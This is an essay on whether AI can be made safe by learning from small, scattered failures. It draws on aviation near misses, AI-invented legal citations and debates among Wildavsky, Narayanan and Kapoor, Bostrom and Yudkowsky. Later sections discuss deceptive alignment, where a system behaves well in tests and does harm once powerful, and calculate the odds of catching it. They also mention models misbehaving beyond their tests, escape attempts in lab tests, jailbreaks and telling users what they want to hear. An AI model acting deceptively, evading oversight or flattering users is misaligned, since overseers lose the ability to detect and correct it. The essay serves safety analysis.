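# Learning by trial and error from small, scattered AI failures

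## What learning by trial and error requires

Trial-and-error learning means making a technology safer by using it, observing its failures and correcting their causes. Engineers in many fields work this way. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low failure rates of aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors partly to lessons from past failures. Whether the method suits artificial intelligence (AI) depends a good deal on the kind of failures that occur, and most AI failures are very different from a plane crash.

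On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was obvious that something had gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent a year on the case and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, which its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarises. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, acted before the investigation ended. On 14 March, about six weeks after the crash, it removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts, according to the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to a congressional committee, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

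Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand people one wrong answer each. Only one person sees each error, and that person may not recognize it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Other courts kept finding the same problem, one brief at a time. When Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, looked for figures in April 2025, he found very few and started his own list. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). These errors are well documented because a court caught and recorded each one, but a wrong answer about a visa deadline or a tax form leaves no such record.

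But aeroplanes and helicopters had been passing close to each other near that airport for years before the crash. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported that the NTSB had counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024, roughly one for every 62 commercial flights in or out. In 85 of them, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", Homendy said, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. An industry famous for its investigations investigated the crash at once, but it had left the records of the close passes unused in a database. Small AI failures have much more in common with the close passes than with the crash.

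### Incidents, near misses, precursors and warning shots

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is a small failure with the same cause as a later, larger one, so people can often identify it with confidence only after the larger failure. Homendy reports 348 encounters at 500 feet or less on the two helicopter routes past the airport between January 2018 and February 2025, with one of several clusters near the place where the aircraft later collided. Each encounter was a near miss when it happened, and after the collision, people could identify some of them as precursors too.

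Published definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reserve "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and put near misses under "AI hazard". The OECD kept that split in its reporting framework, Perset, Aranda and Rispal's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm and near misses as incidents, and note that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. The difference matters because an aviation regulator that collected only harmful events would have had nothing from those 348 encounters until the night 67 people died. The OECD definition does suit scattered errors in one way, because it covers a "series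 of events". Perset and Aranda explain that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

A warning shot is a failure grave enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to respond. *Warning shot*, a glossary entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a much higher threshold, reserving the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about even worse ones. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on the post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, has a more basic objection, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible happened, some people will see a warning where others see a minor bug with an easy patch. Gwern is right that the label involves a judgement, and so does "near miss". Pilots can measure the distance between two aircraft, but nobody has an agreed measure of how close a misbehaving AI system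 came to doing serious damage.

### Five conditions

For a failure to make a technology safer, someone has to notice it and trace it to its cause. The people affected have to survive it and be able to undo the damage. The failure has to have something in common with larger failures, and someone has to correct the cause before the system changes.

Learning from an error requires noticing it, and an unnoticed error can do damage for years, like a pipe leaking inside a wall. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. Anyone can detect an invented case with a free lookup tool. Seeing that a real case does not support the point at issue takes a careful reading. If the AI has conceded an argument that the client needed, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Such errors can pass for ordinary legal writing, and even the strongest models make them.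 Users therefore correct the conspicuous errors first, which may not be the worst.

Attribution means tracing a harm to the product, component or decision that caused it, and without it any repair is guesswork. Attribution is easier when harms are clustered. If forty guests fall ill after the same wedding, a health inspector can start with the food served there. One person who falls ill after eating in four places that day can only guess which meal was responsible. With AI, the cause is even harder to find, because the fault may lie in the model, another firm's instructions to it, the documents fed into it or what the user typed. Wei and Heim point out that knowledge of an incident may be scattered along that supply chain.

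Learning by trial and error requires errors that people can survive, which is why it suits riding a bicycle but not packing a parachute. The political economist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials should proceed by small successive changes because they can then correct missteps fairly quickly. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, finds this optimistic wherever one misstep could bring ruin. Organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents seem to agree, since Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning" among their common traits. It also matters whether an error can be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

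A small failure also has to be related to the large one people fear. A driver whose car won't start on cold mornings may learn that the battery is weak, but not whether the brakes work. The link was close in the midair collision over the Potomac. Homendy explains that a helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways. Anyone who had studied the earlier close passes would have found the same geometry as in the collision, which killed 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to regularly review its routes and data as part of the probable cause. It is much less obvious whether an invented court case has any comparable link to a catastrophe.

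Finally, somebody has to make the correction in time. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus argues that learning while doing makes sense for officials who manage rivers and forests only if there is a gap in knowledge that matters, they can fill it soon enough to be of use, and they can still adjust the original decision. A team can want to learn and still not meet these conditions. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, ten of them at a national space research centre. The engineers said that teams passed on lessons informally, lost them when colleagues left, and had the same failures again. The sample is small, and two of the ten were co-authors of the study, but one would expect the habit of learning from failure to be strongest in workplaces like these.

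Several of these conditions are easier to meet when trials are planned. The management scholar Sim Sitkin argued for deliberate small losses in *Learning Through Failure* (1992). According to a summary by ATD, an association for workplace trainers, he holds that useful failures come from planned trials that are small and short, so that people can find the cause. Doremus similarly distinguishes "active" adaptive management, which runs deliberate experiments, from the more common "passive" kind, which monitors whatever happens. AI companies do run controlled tests, but the scattered errors of everyday use belong to the passive kind, and a company can learn only from those it monitors.

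### From a thousand failures to five

An invented example shows how quickly failures drop out of sight. Suppose that an AI system causes 1,000 harmful events. People recognise 10% of them as the AI's doing, report 10% of those, and investigators look into half of the reports:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5

Because the rates multiply, raising the lowest ones would help most. If investigators took up every report, they would have ten cases instead of five. Reporting rates can be much higher than the invented 10%. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, investigators would have about 45 cases. The other 900 events would still go unreported, because nobody reports a harm to an AI company without suspecting the AI, while the cause of a bird strike is rarely in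 doubt.

Five cases might be enough if all 1,000 events had one cause. But if 20 of them shared a flaw that could one day cause a disaster, and each event independently had a 0.5% chance of being investigated, investigators would have about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. They would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. The real odds would be higher if dangerous events stood out and lower if they looked routine.

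What happens after an investigation depends on how companies build and replace their models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Staff and sometimes outsiders test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The company adds filters and monitoring, releases the model to the public and to other firms, and often replaces it within months. Many models now work as AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, so their mistakes can include deleting files as well as writing something wrong. Because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, engineers often have no faulty line to correct. They can quickly block a symptom with a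 filter. Further training may address the underlying cause, but it takes longer and can unintentionally change other behaviour.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigation and repair take nine months and that the company replaces its model every four. A failure occurs on the day model A comes out. Model B replaces A in month four, and model C replaces B in month eight. When the fix arrives in month nine, C has been in use for a month and A has been gone for five. If the failure had occurred in A's last month, the fix would have arrived after model D replaced C. The fix may still help if the later models inherited the flaw from shared data or training methods, but the flaw may also have disappeared or changed into a form that the fix misses. The engineers cannot know which until they test the new model, and by then everyone who used B has gone without the fix.

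Fast replacement can help as well. Charlotin logged 462 filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools, which did not require anyone to investigate 2,334 cases. But invented citations are about the easiest AI error to verify, and judges had been complaining about them in public since 2023. The decline is therefore good evidence that developers can correct a scattered error once everyone knows about it, but weak evidence about errors that pass for ordinary legal writing.

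Researchers and writers disagree about how well trial and error can make AI safe. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that it is the best general route to safety, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reason similarly about AI. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it fails for the gravest AI risks. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that AIs may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way while they are "still dumb enough to be passively safe". A third view, to which Wei and Heim's case for incident reporting lends support, is that trial and error can work for AI, but only after someone sets up the reporting and investigation that aviation has and AI mostly lacks.

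## The case for correcting errors as they appear

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that reformers should change society piecemeal. A government that introduces a new form of health insurance can see whether it works, and if it fails, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. If the government rebuilds everything at once, it cannot tell which change caused which result. Lindblom argued for small successive changes out of a similar doubt about foresight. He thought officials could never rank every goal and compare every option, so they did better to compare a few policies close to the present one and try again if the result disappointed them.

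Popper and Lindblom were writing about laws and public services, where people usually survive a mistake and can complain about it. Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to technologies that could kill people, and some of today's arguments about AI borrow directly from him.

### Wildavsky's argument

On 28 March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident made Wildavsky's recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", look badly timed. He defended it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April. The title refers to a rule he thought critics of technology were proposing, that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He rejected this rule, arguing that people who make no errors learn nothing.

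Aaron Wildavsky's first reason was that he doubted officials often know enough to prevent a harm. They need to know what will happen, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse, as he and Adam Wildavsky explain in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an economics website. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an undated radio interview with Michael Phillips, he said he had looked for successful predictions of the important developments of his lifetime, such as nuclear warfare and the computer revolution, and had found none. He was exaggerating, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. AIDS is a better example, because nobody foresaw the disease and so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but doctors could draw on a biotechnology industry that already existed. Meanwhile, officials spend money trying to prevent many harms that never arrive or turn out to be mild.

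A ban on trials also blocks the discovery of safer methods. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and they improve as people use them and fix the faults. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived if its makers had been required to prove it safe. He developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), one of the book's principles is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but it also kills germs that would make people ill. A regulator who banned every carcinogen would have to ban chlorination, which would expose people to those germs again.

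Suppressing a risk in one place can also move it somewhere else. A country that gives up nuclear power still needs electricity, and it takes on the dangers of whatever replaces the reactors. If the replacement costs more, poor people lose income that would have protected their health. Wildavsky's letter also describes how expensive safety rules drive out small firms, leave large organisations in charge and make everyone respond to danger in the same way. Accidents that people foresaw become rarer, but a surprise can do enormous damage because it hits everyone at once.

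Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his book, a free society builds resilience by letting many people make "small forays into the world". Some of them fail, and others learn from those failures. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that the whole stays stable because its parts take risks, just as a city stays fed even though individual restaurants go bankrupt. Short points out that this works only if the failure of one part does not also disable its backups. If a thousand companies build on one AI model, a flaw in the model can make all their products fail together, so the products are not a thousand separate trials. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

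Wildavsky stated his theory more confidently than the evidence supports. His main evidence was that people had become healthier while their societies kept introducing new hazards, so the benefits of new things must have outweighed the dangers. But Short objects that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. Short also credits some of the improvement to governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. In *The Rise of Resilience* (2010), Boin, Comfort and Demchak write that Wildavsky's book earned much praise but "never inspired much empirical work".

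Short also objects, on grounds of fairness, that Wildavsky adds up the benefits to society as a whole and gives little attention to who is harmed by the errors. Someone who misses a visa deadline because of a chatbot suffers for a lesson that will mostly help other people, if anyone learns it at all.

### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

Wildavsky never ruled out prevention, and he gave more than one test for when to use it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if the world were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they added that the list of possible nightmares is endless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for disasters that never come. In the 1979 letter, he proposed guarding against only the most likely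 or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they appeared. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry.

Short reports that *Searching for Safety* sets a stricter test, under which anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict what will change and also know what to do about it. If they can do only one of these, Wildavsky still wanted more resilience and less anticipation. He told Phillips that public-health measures meet the test because officials know what is coming and have a remedy that is no worse than the disease.

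These tests conflict when the possible disaster is unprecedented. For an AI system that could escape human control, the severity of the harm would favor prevention, but the lack of knowledge would favor trial and error, because nobody can say when an escape would happen or what would reliably stop it. In the interview, Wildavsky seemed to lean toward trial and error. Critics of genetically engineered organisms conceded that a disaster was unlikely but said that it could be very bad. He thought it foolish to give up large benefits for that reason, and pointed out that in all the years of such work nobody had caught even a cold. But that record is reassuring only if the early trials would have revealed the danger.

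### From nuclear power to AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer quotes Wildavsky in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He contrasts two starting points for regulation. Under the precautionary principle, developers must show that a product is harmless before they offer it. Under "permissionless innovation", they may experiment unless someone makes a good case for stopping them. Thierer prefers the second because bans interrupt the learning curve, the process by which makers discover mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs. Rules written in advance can also miss harms nobody foresaw. He expects most algorithmic failures to be mundane and would leave them largely to lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

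Thierer makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He puts autonomous weapons in this group, and perhaps some police profiling. The list is loose because he joins its items with "or", so a harm that was merely tangible would qualify. It is also unclear whether a catastrophe would qualify if nobody could show that it was probable.

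His remedies also depend on victims knowing what happened to them. Someone who loses $300 in benefits because of an AI adviser's mistake may never learn of it, and few lawyers would take the case anyway. Short made a similar point in 1990, noting that accident law had failed to deter companies from causing injuries that take a long time to appear.

AI companies defend gradual release in much the same way. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. The company explains why it changed its approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump, which would make today's systems useful mainly for practising extreme caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it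 believes that studying each one in use is how to make the next one safe. It calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases systems in stages, watches how people use and misuse them, and gives society time to adapt. It says it may still limit a risky model to trusted users or controlled settings.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement favours release unless someone has incontrovertible proof of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also predicts that AGI will make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, replies in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that being able to predict such upheaval does not make it safe.

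MIRI is right that smooth progress is not enough. Trial and error depends on people correcting the faults of one system before a much more capable one replaces it, and even smooth progress can be too fast for that. The company in the earlier example could not keep up because its repairs took nine months.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people will usually have time for such corrections. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the world, but factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Similarly, a new AI method can appear quickly, but the products, habits and rules needed to use it develop slowly.

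Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Their earlier review of about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that don't show up in tests. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor present the tool as a reason for slow adoption, but it is also an awkward example for them, because hospitals were already using it on patients when the fault was discovered.

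Self-driving cars fit the theory better. Developers repeatedly let the cars drive in somewhat harder conditions, collected data and improved the software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much harder each round could be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to treat other AI systems this way, trusting them with consequential tasks only after they have proved reliable in minor ones. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

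The correction still depends on someone knowing whom to blame. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, everyone can see which company built it, and that company's reputation suffers at once. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in how these companies fared, although they have only four companies to compare. Critics blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, and neither markets nor regulators have forced much change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot's scattered errors look more like the harms attributed to social media, so by their reasoning market pressure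 will do little to correct such errors until someone collects the evidence.

For policy, they turn to the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four approaches to governing a new technology in 2017. An AI adviser that helps people fill in tax forms can illustrate all four:

| Approach | When it acts | What it might mean for the tax adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | A regulator estimates how often it will err and at what cost |
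| Precaution | Before harm | The company may not sell it until it has shown that it is safe |
| Liability | After harm | A taxpayer who loses money can sue |
| Resilience | After harm | The tax office spots unusual errors and lets people correct them without penalty |

Marchant and Stevens thought risk analysis and precaution suited AI poorly because its risks are hard to determine before use. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They think liability is better but still limited, since it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They favour resilience, though in their version much of the work comes before the harm. The tax office in the example has to build its error detection and write its lenient rule before anyone needs them. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, similarly recommends that governments decide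 in advance which events will trigger which response, so that their policy does not depend on one forecast being right.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that any shock could damage, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third contains defences that would help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting, which would require companies to report harms linked to their products. They see a particular need for such evidence because the AI Incident Database, a public collection, takes its cases from news reports. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They recommend the fourth, which includes open models and competition among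 regulators, only cautiously, because it would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Most of this is still a proposal. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI governance focuses heavily on prevention, has begun to consider incident reporting, and has produced few plans for managing a crisis.

### The cost of extraordinary measures

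In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

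They argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the enriched uranium that bombs need is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to license releases, restrict downloadable models and perhaps control what researchers may publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail and society would have few other defences, which is the danger Wildavsky warned of in uniform protection.

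The US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite computer security, where developers responded to internet worms by finding and patching flaws instead of restricting access to computers.

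Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weaker against modest restrictions. They accept that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a few extra months may help a hospital with old software a great deal. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for the slow adoption that delays AI's effects elsewhere, and that the transition will not be "smooth by default". Resilience requires much more from government than a ban does. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well, which helps to explain why extraordinary measures look tempting.

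### Would a dangerous system fail its earlier tests?

The whole case depends on the claim that a dangerous system's faults would show up while the stakes were low. One difficulty is that people don't have to start with low-stakes uses. A hospital may spend a year evaluating new software, but a clerk there can paste a patient's file into a chatbot on the day the chatbot comes out. Another difficulty is that one model's good record doesn't necessarily apply to the next. If a company replaces its model every few months, users may trust the new one with serious work because the old one handled small jobs well. OpenAI itself describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive".

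Deception is a harder problem. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves well during testing and does harm once it has enough power. Such a system would pass the early tests that the clumsy paperclip robot would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Bostrom goes further and argues that we should expect a dangerous system to behave well in early tests if it is clever enough.

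Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers already test for it and can use AI to help detect it. They can also examine a model's internal workings, although the value of this depends on how they design the model and how much they invest in understanding it. If a deceptive system passes these checks, other defences remain, such as limits on what it can access and human approval for important decisions.

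Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows where this reply is strong. A clumsy system that misbehaves in 1% of minor tasks has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 of them without a failure. A perfect deceiver completes all 1,000 every time, so the tests remove nearly every clumsy system and no perfect deceivers. But real deceivers may make mistakes. If one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in each task, testers who check everything have about a 63% chance of catching it at least once:

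1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the same 1,000 tasks take place in 1,000 homes and offices, and each slip has the 0.5% chance of investigation from the earlier example, the chance of catching the system falls from 63% to about 0.5%. Engineers who watch closely can work on deception, but ordinary public use is a poor way to find it.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. While monitoring this limited use, it found that the model misbehaved in ways its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. The company regards the episode as support for iterative deployment, and the correction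 does seem to have worked.

Even close monitoring helps only if people can still stop the system when they discover the problem. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in *Risk and Resilience For Unknown, Unquantifiable, Systemic, and Unlikely/Catastrophic Threats* (2015) that humanity can do little to become resilient against an AI vastly more powerful than itself. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect to face such an AI. They think people working with AI will remain about as capable as any AI alone, and that people can keep AI systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. If they are wrong, calling deception an engineering problem is much less reassuring, because engineers might get only one attempt to solve it.

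## The case that early failures will not teach what matters

Critics of learning by trial and error often argue only that it looks hopeless if engineers get just one attempt at controlling a very powerful AI. They tend to combine three separate arguments. The first, finality, is that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no one able to respond. The second is that there may be a break between weak and strong AI, in which case the failures of today's systems would teach little about the systems people fear most. The third, accumulation, is that harms can add up even if none of them is bad enough to make people act.

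A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The arguments from a break and from accumulation are in tension, because if small harms add up to the disaster, anyone who studies them is studying part of the disaster itself.

### Finality

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom contrasts such risks with the dangers that shaped our habits, such as poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza, Chernobyl and two world wars. Humanity survived these, and such disasters happened often enough for people to change how they dealt with them. He concludes that we cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, because we would have no chance to try again after a failure.

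He counts the first test of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk. Some people worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The worry turned out to be groundless, but nobody could safely check it by exploding a bomb, so physicists had to calculate the answer beforehand.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that people cannot rely on trial and error to prevent an existential catastrophe. They must foresee the danger, win support for acting against a harm that has never happened, and get their precautions right enough the first time. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie apply this argument to AI and write that learning from such a catastrophe becomes impossible "by definition".

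The argument has three premises: that an AI failure could be final, that only survivors who still have some power can learn from a failure, and that nothing that happens earlier teaches enough to prevent the final one. Only the second is true by definition, and it is easy to mistake the other two for equally certain. Many people doubt that AI could end civilisation, and whether earlier failures teach enough depends on what those failures are.

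*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the greater the possible damage, the less it should take for people to treat a risk seriously. This is a fair answer to someone who ignores AI risk because nobody has proved it. But it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk, and someone who takes the risk very seriously could still think that studying small failures is the best protection available.

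The best reply to Bostrom is that only the last failure is final, so people can still study the ones before it. Bostrom concedes something like this in a footnote, noting that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy our species. Meteors are a favourable case, since a big rock behaves much like a small one and both leave craters that geologists can count. Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

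Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which he rejects. He argues that researchers can tell whether they are making progress because they can already reproduce some alignment failures in miniature and know of standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet.

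Some invented numbers show how much this reply is worth. Suppose that a company releases ten generations of a model and that each has a 5% chance of causing a final failure. The chance of getting through all ten is about 60%:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Now suppose the company learns enough from small failures to cut the risk by a fifth with each new generation, from 5% to 4%, then to 3.2%, and so on. The chance of getting through all ten rises to about 80%. Learning has halved the danger, but a one-in-five chance of ruin remains. About a quarter of that remaining risk comes from the first generation, before the company has had any failures to learn from. If those numbers were roughly right, people would want to learn from small failures and also have some protection in place before the first release.

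Bostrom calls that protection "a tall order" and thinks few institutions are capable of it. Poor imitations of foresight can also backfire, because leaders may use a speculative danger to justify aggression, expensive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thinks the net result could easily be more existential risk. Wildavsky would have agreed with nearly all of this, but he concluded that societies should rely less on foresight, whereas Bostrom wants them to get better at it. Bostrom does leave some room for a warning shot. One of his grounds for hope is that a major but survivable catastrophe might focus people's attention, though he calls this the worst possible way for that to happen.

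No observation could count against the premise that is true by definition. The claim that a final failure is possible is also hard to test. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to use, causes enormous harm and allows no effective defence. A critical essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, points out that statistics cannot settle whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. A long run of survivable inventions is only weak evidence that the next one will be survivable too.

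But people can test whether they learn enough from earlier failures. Investigators could use small AI failures to forecast how often larger ones will happen and what form they will take. If the forecasts kept coming true as the failures grew, that would count heavily against Bostrom's pessimism about learning, although such forecasts are least reliable where a few rare events cause most of the damage. It would also count against that pessimism if an AI seized control of something important, such as a national payment system, and people took it back, because this would show that people can survive a failure at that level.

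### A break between weak and strong AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think early failures will mislead. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two stages. In the first, which they call Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, so engineers can watch their failures and try again. In the second, After, an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Engineers have to use the first stage to develop methods that will work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some testing is possible. For instance, researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and train it not to try. But they hold that the case that matters will always differ somewhat from the test.

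They apply the same division to warning shots. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people would draw their lessons from that weaker AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger had been AI in the wrong hands, and that everyone must let them hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its restrictions, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to see through the trick, and that the remedy was a smarter one. Neither response is absurd as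 an answer to bioterrorism, but both would bring superintelligence closer, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares most want to prevent.

Those who expect early failures to teach the wrong lesson argue that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds, so experts will never agree on what any one event means. They also argue that the evidence tends to arrive first in its mildest form. For example, an AI tries to escape, but only occasionally and in an artificial laboratory test, and it may only be playing a role. When a later model tries a little harder, that is no longer news. *The Lemoine Effect* warns governments against waiting for "a blaring siren that may never sound".

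Another reason is that developers often cannot find out what went wrong. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire in their Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA identified the probable cause as a silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a coolant line that was prone to leaks. Its engineers also found that the fire was so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because the crew could not open the hatch until they had released the pressure inside, using controls that were behind the flames. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning why it happened. They compare the developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad and did not know that mercury was the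 poison. As an example, they point out that in August 2025 models still told users what they wanted to hear, months after highly publicised cases involving psychosis and suicide.

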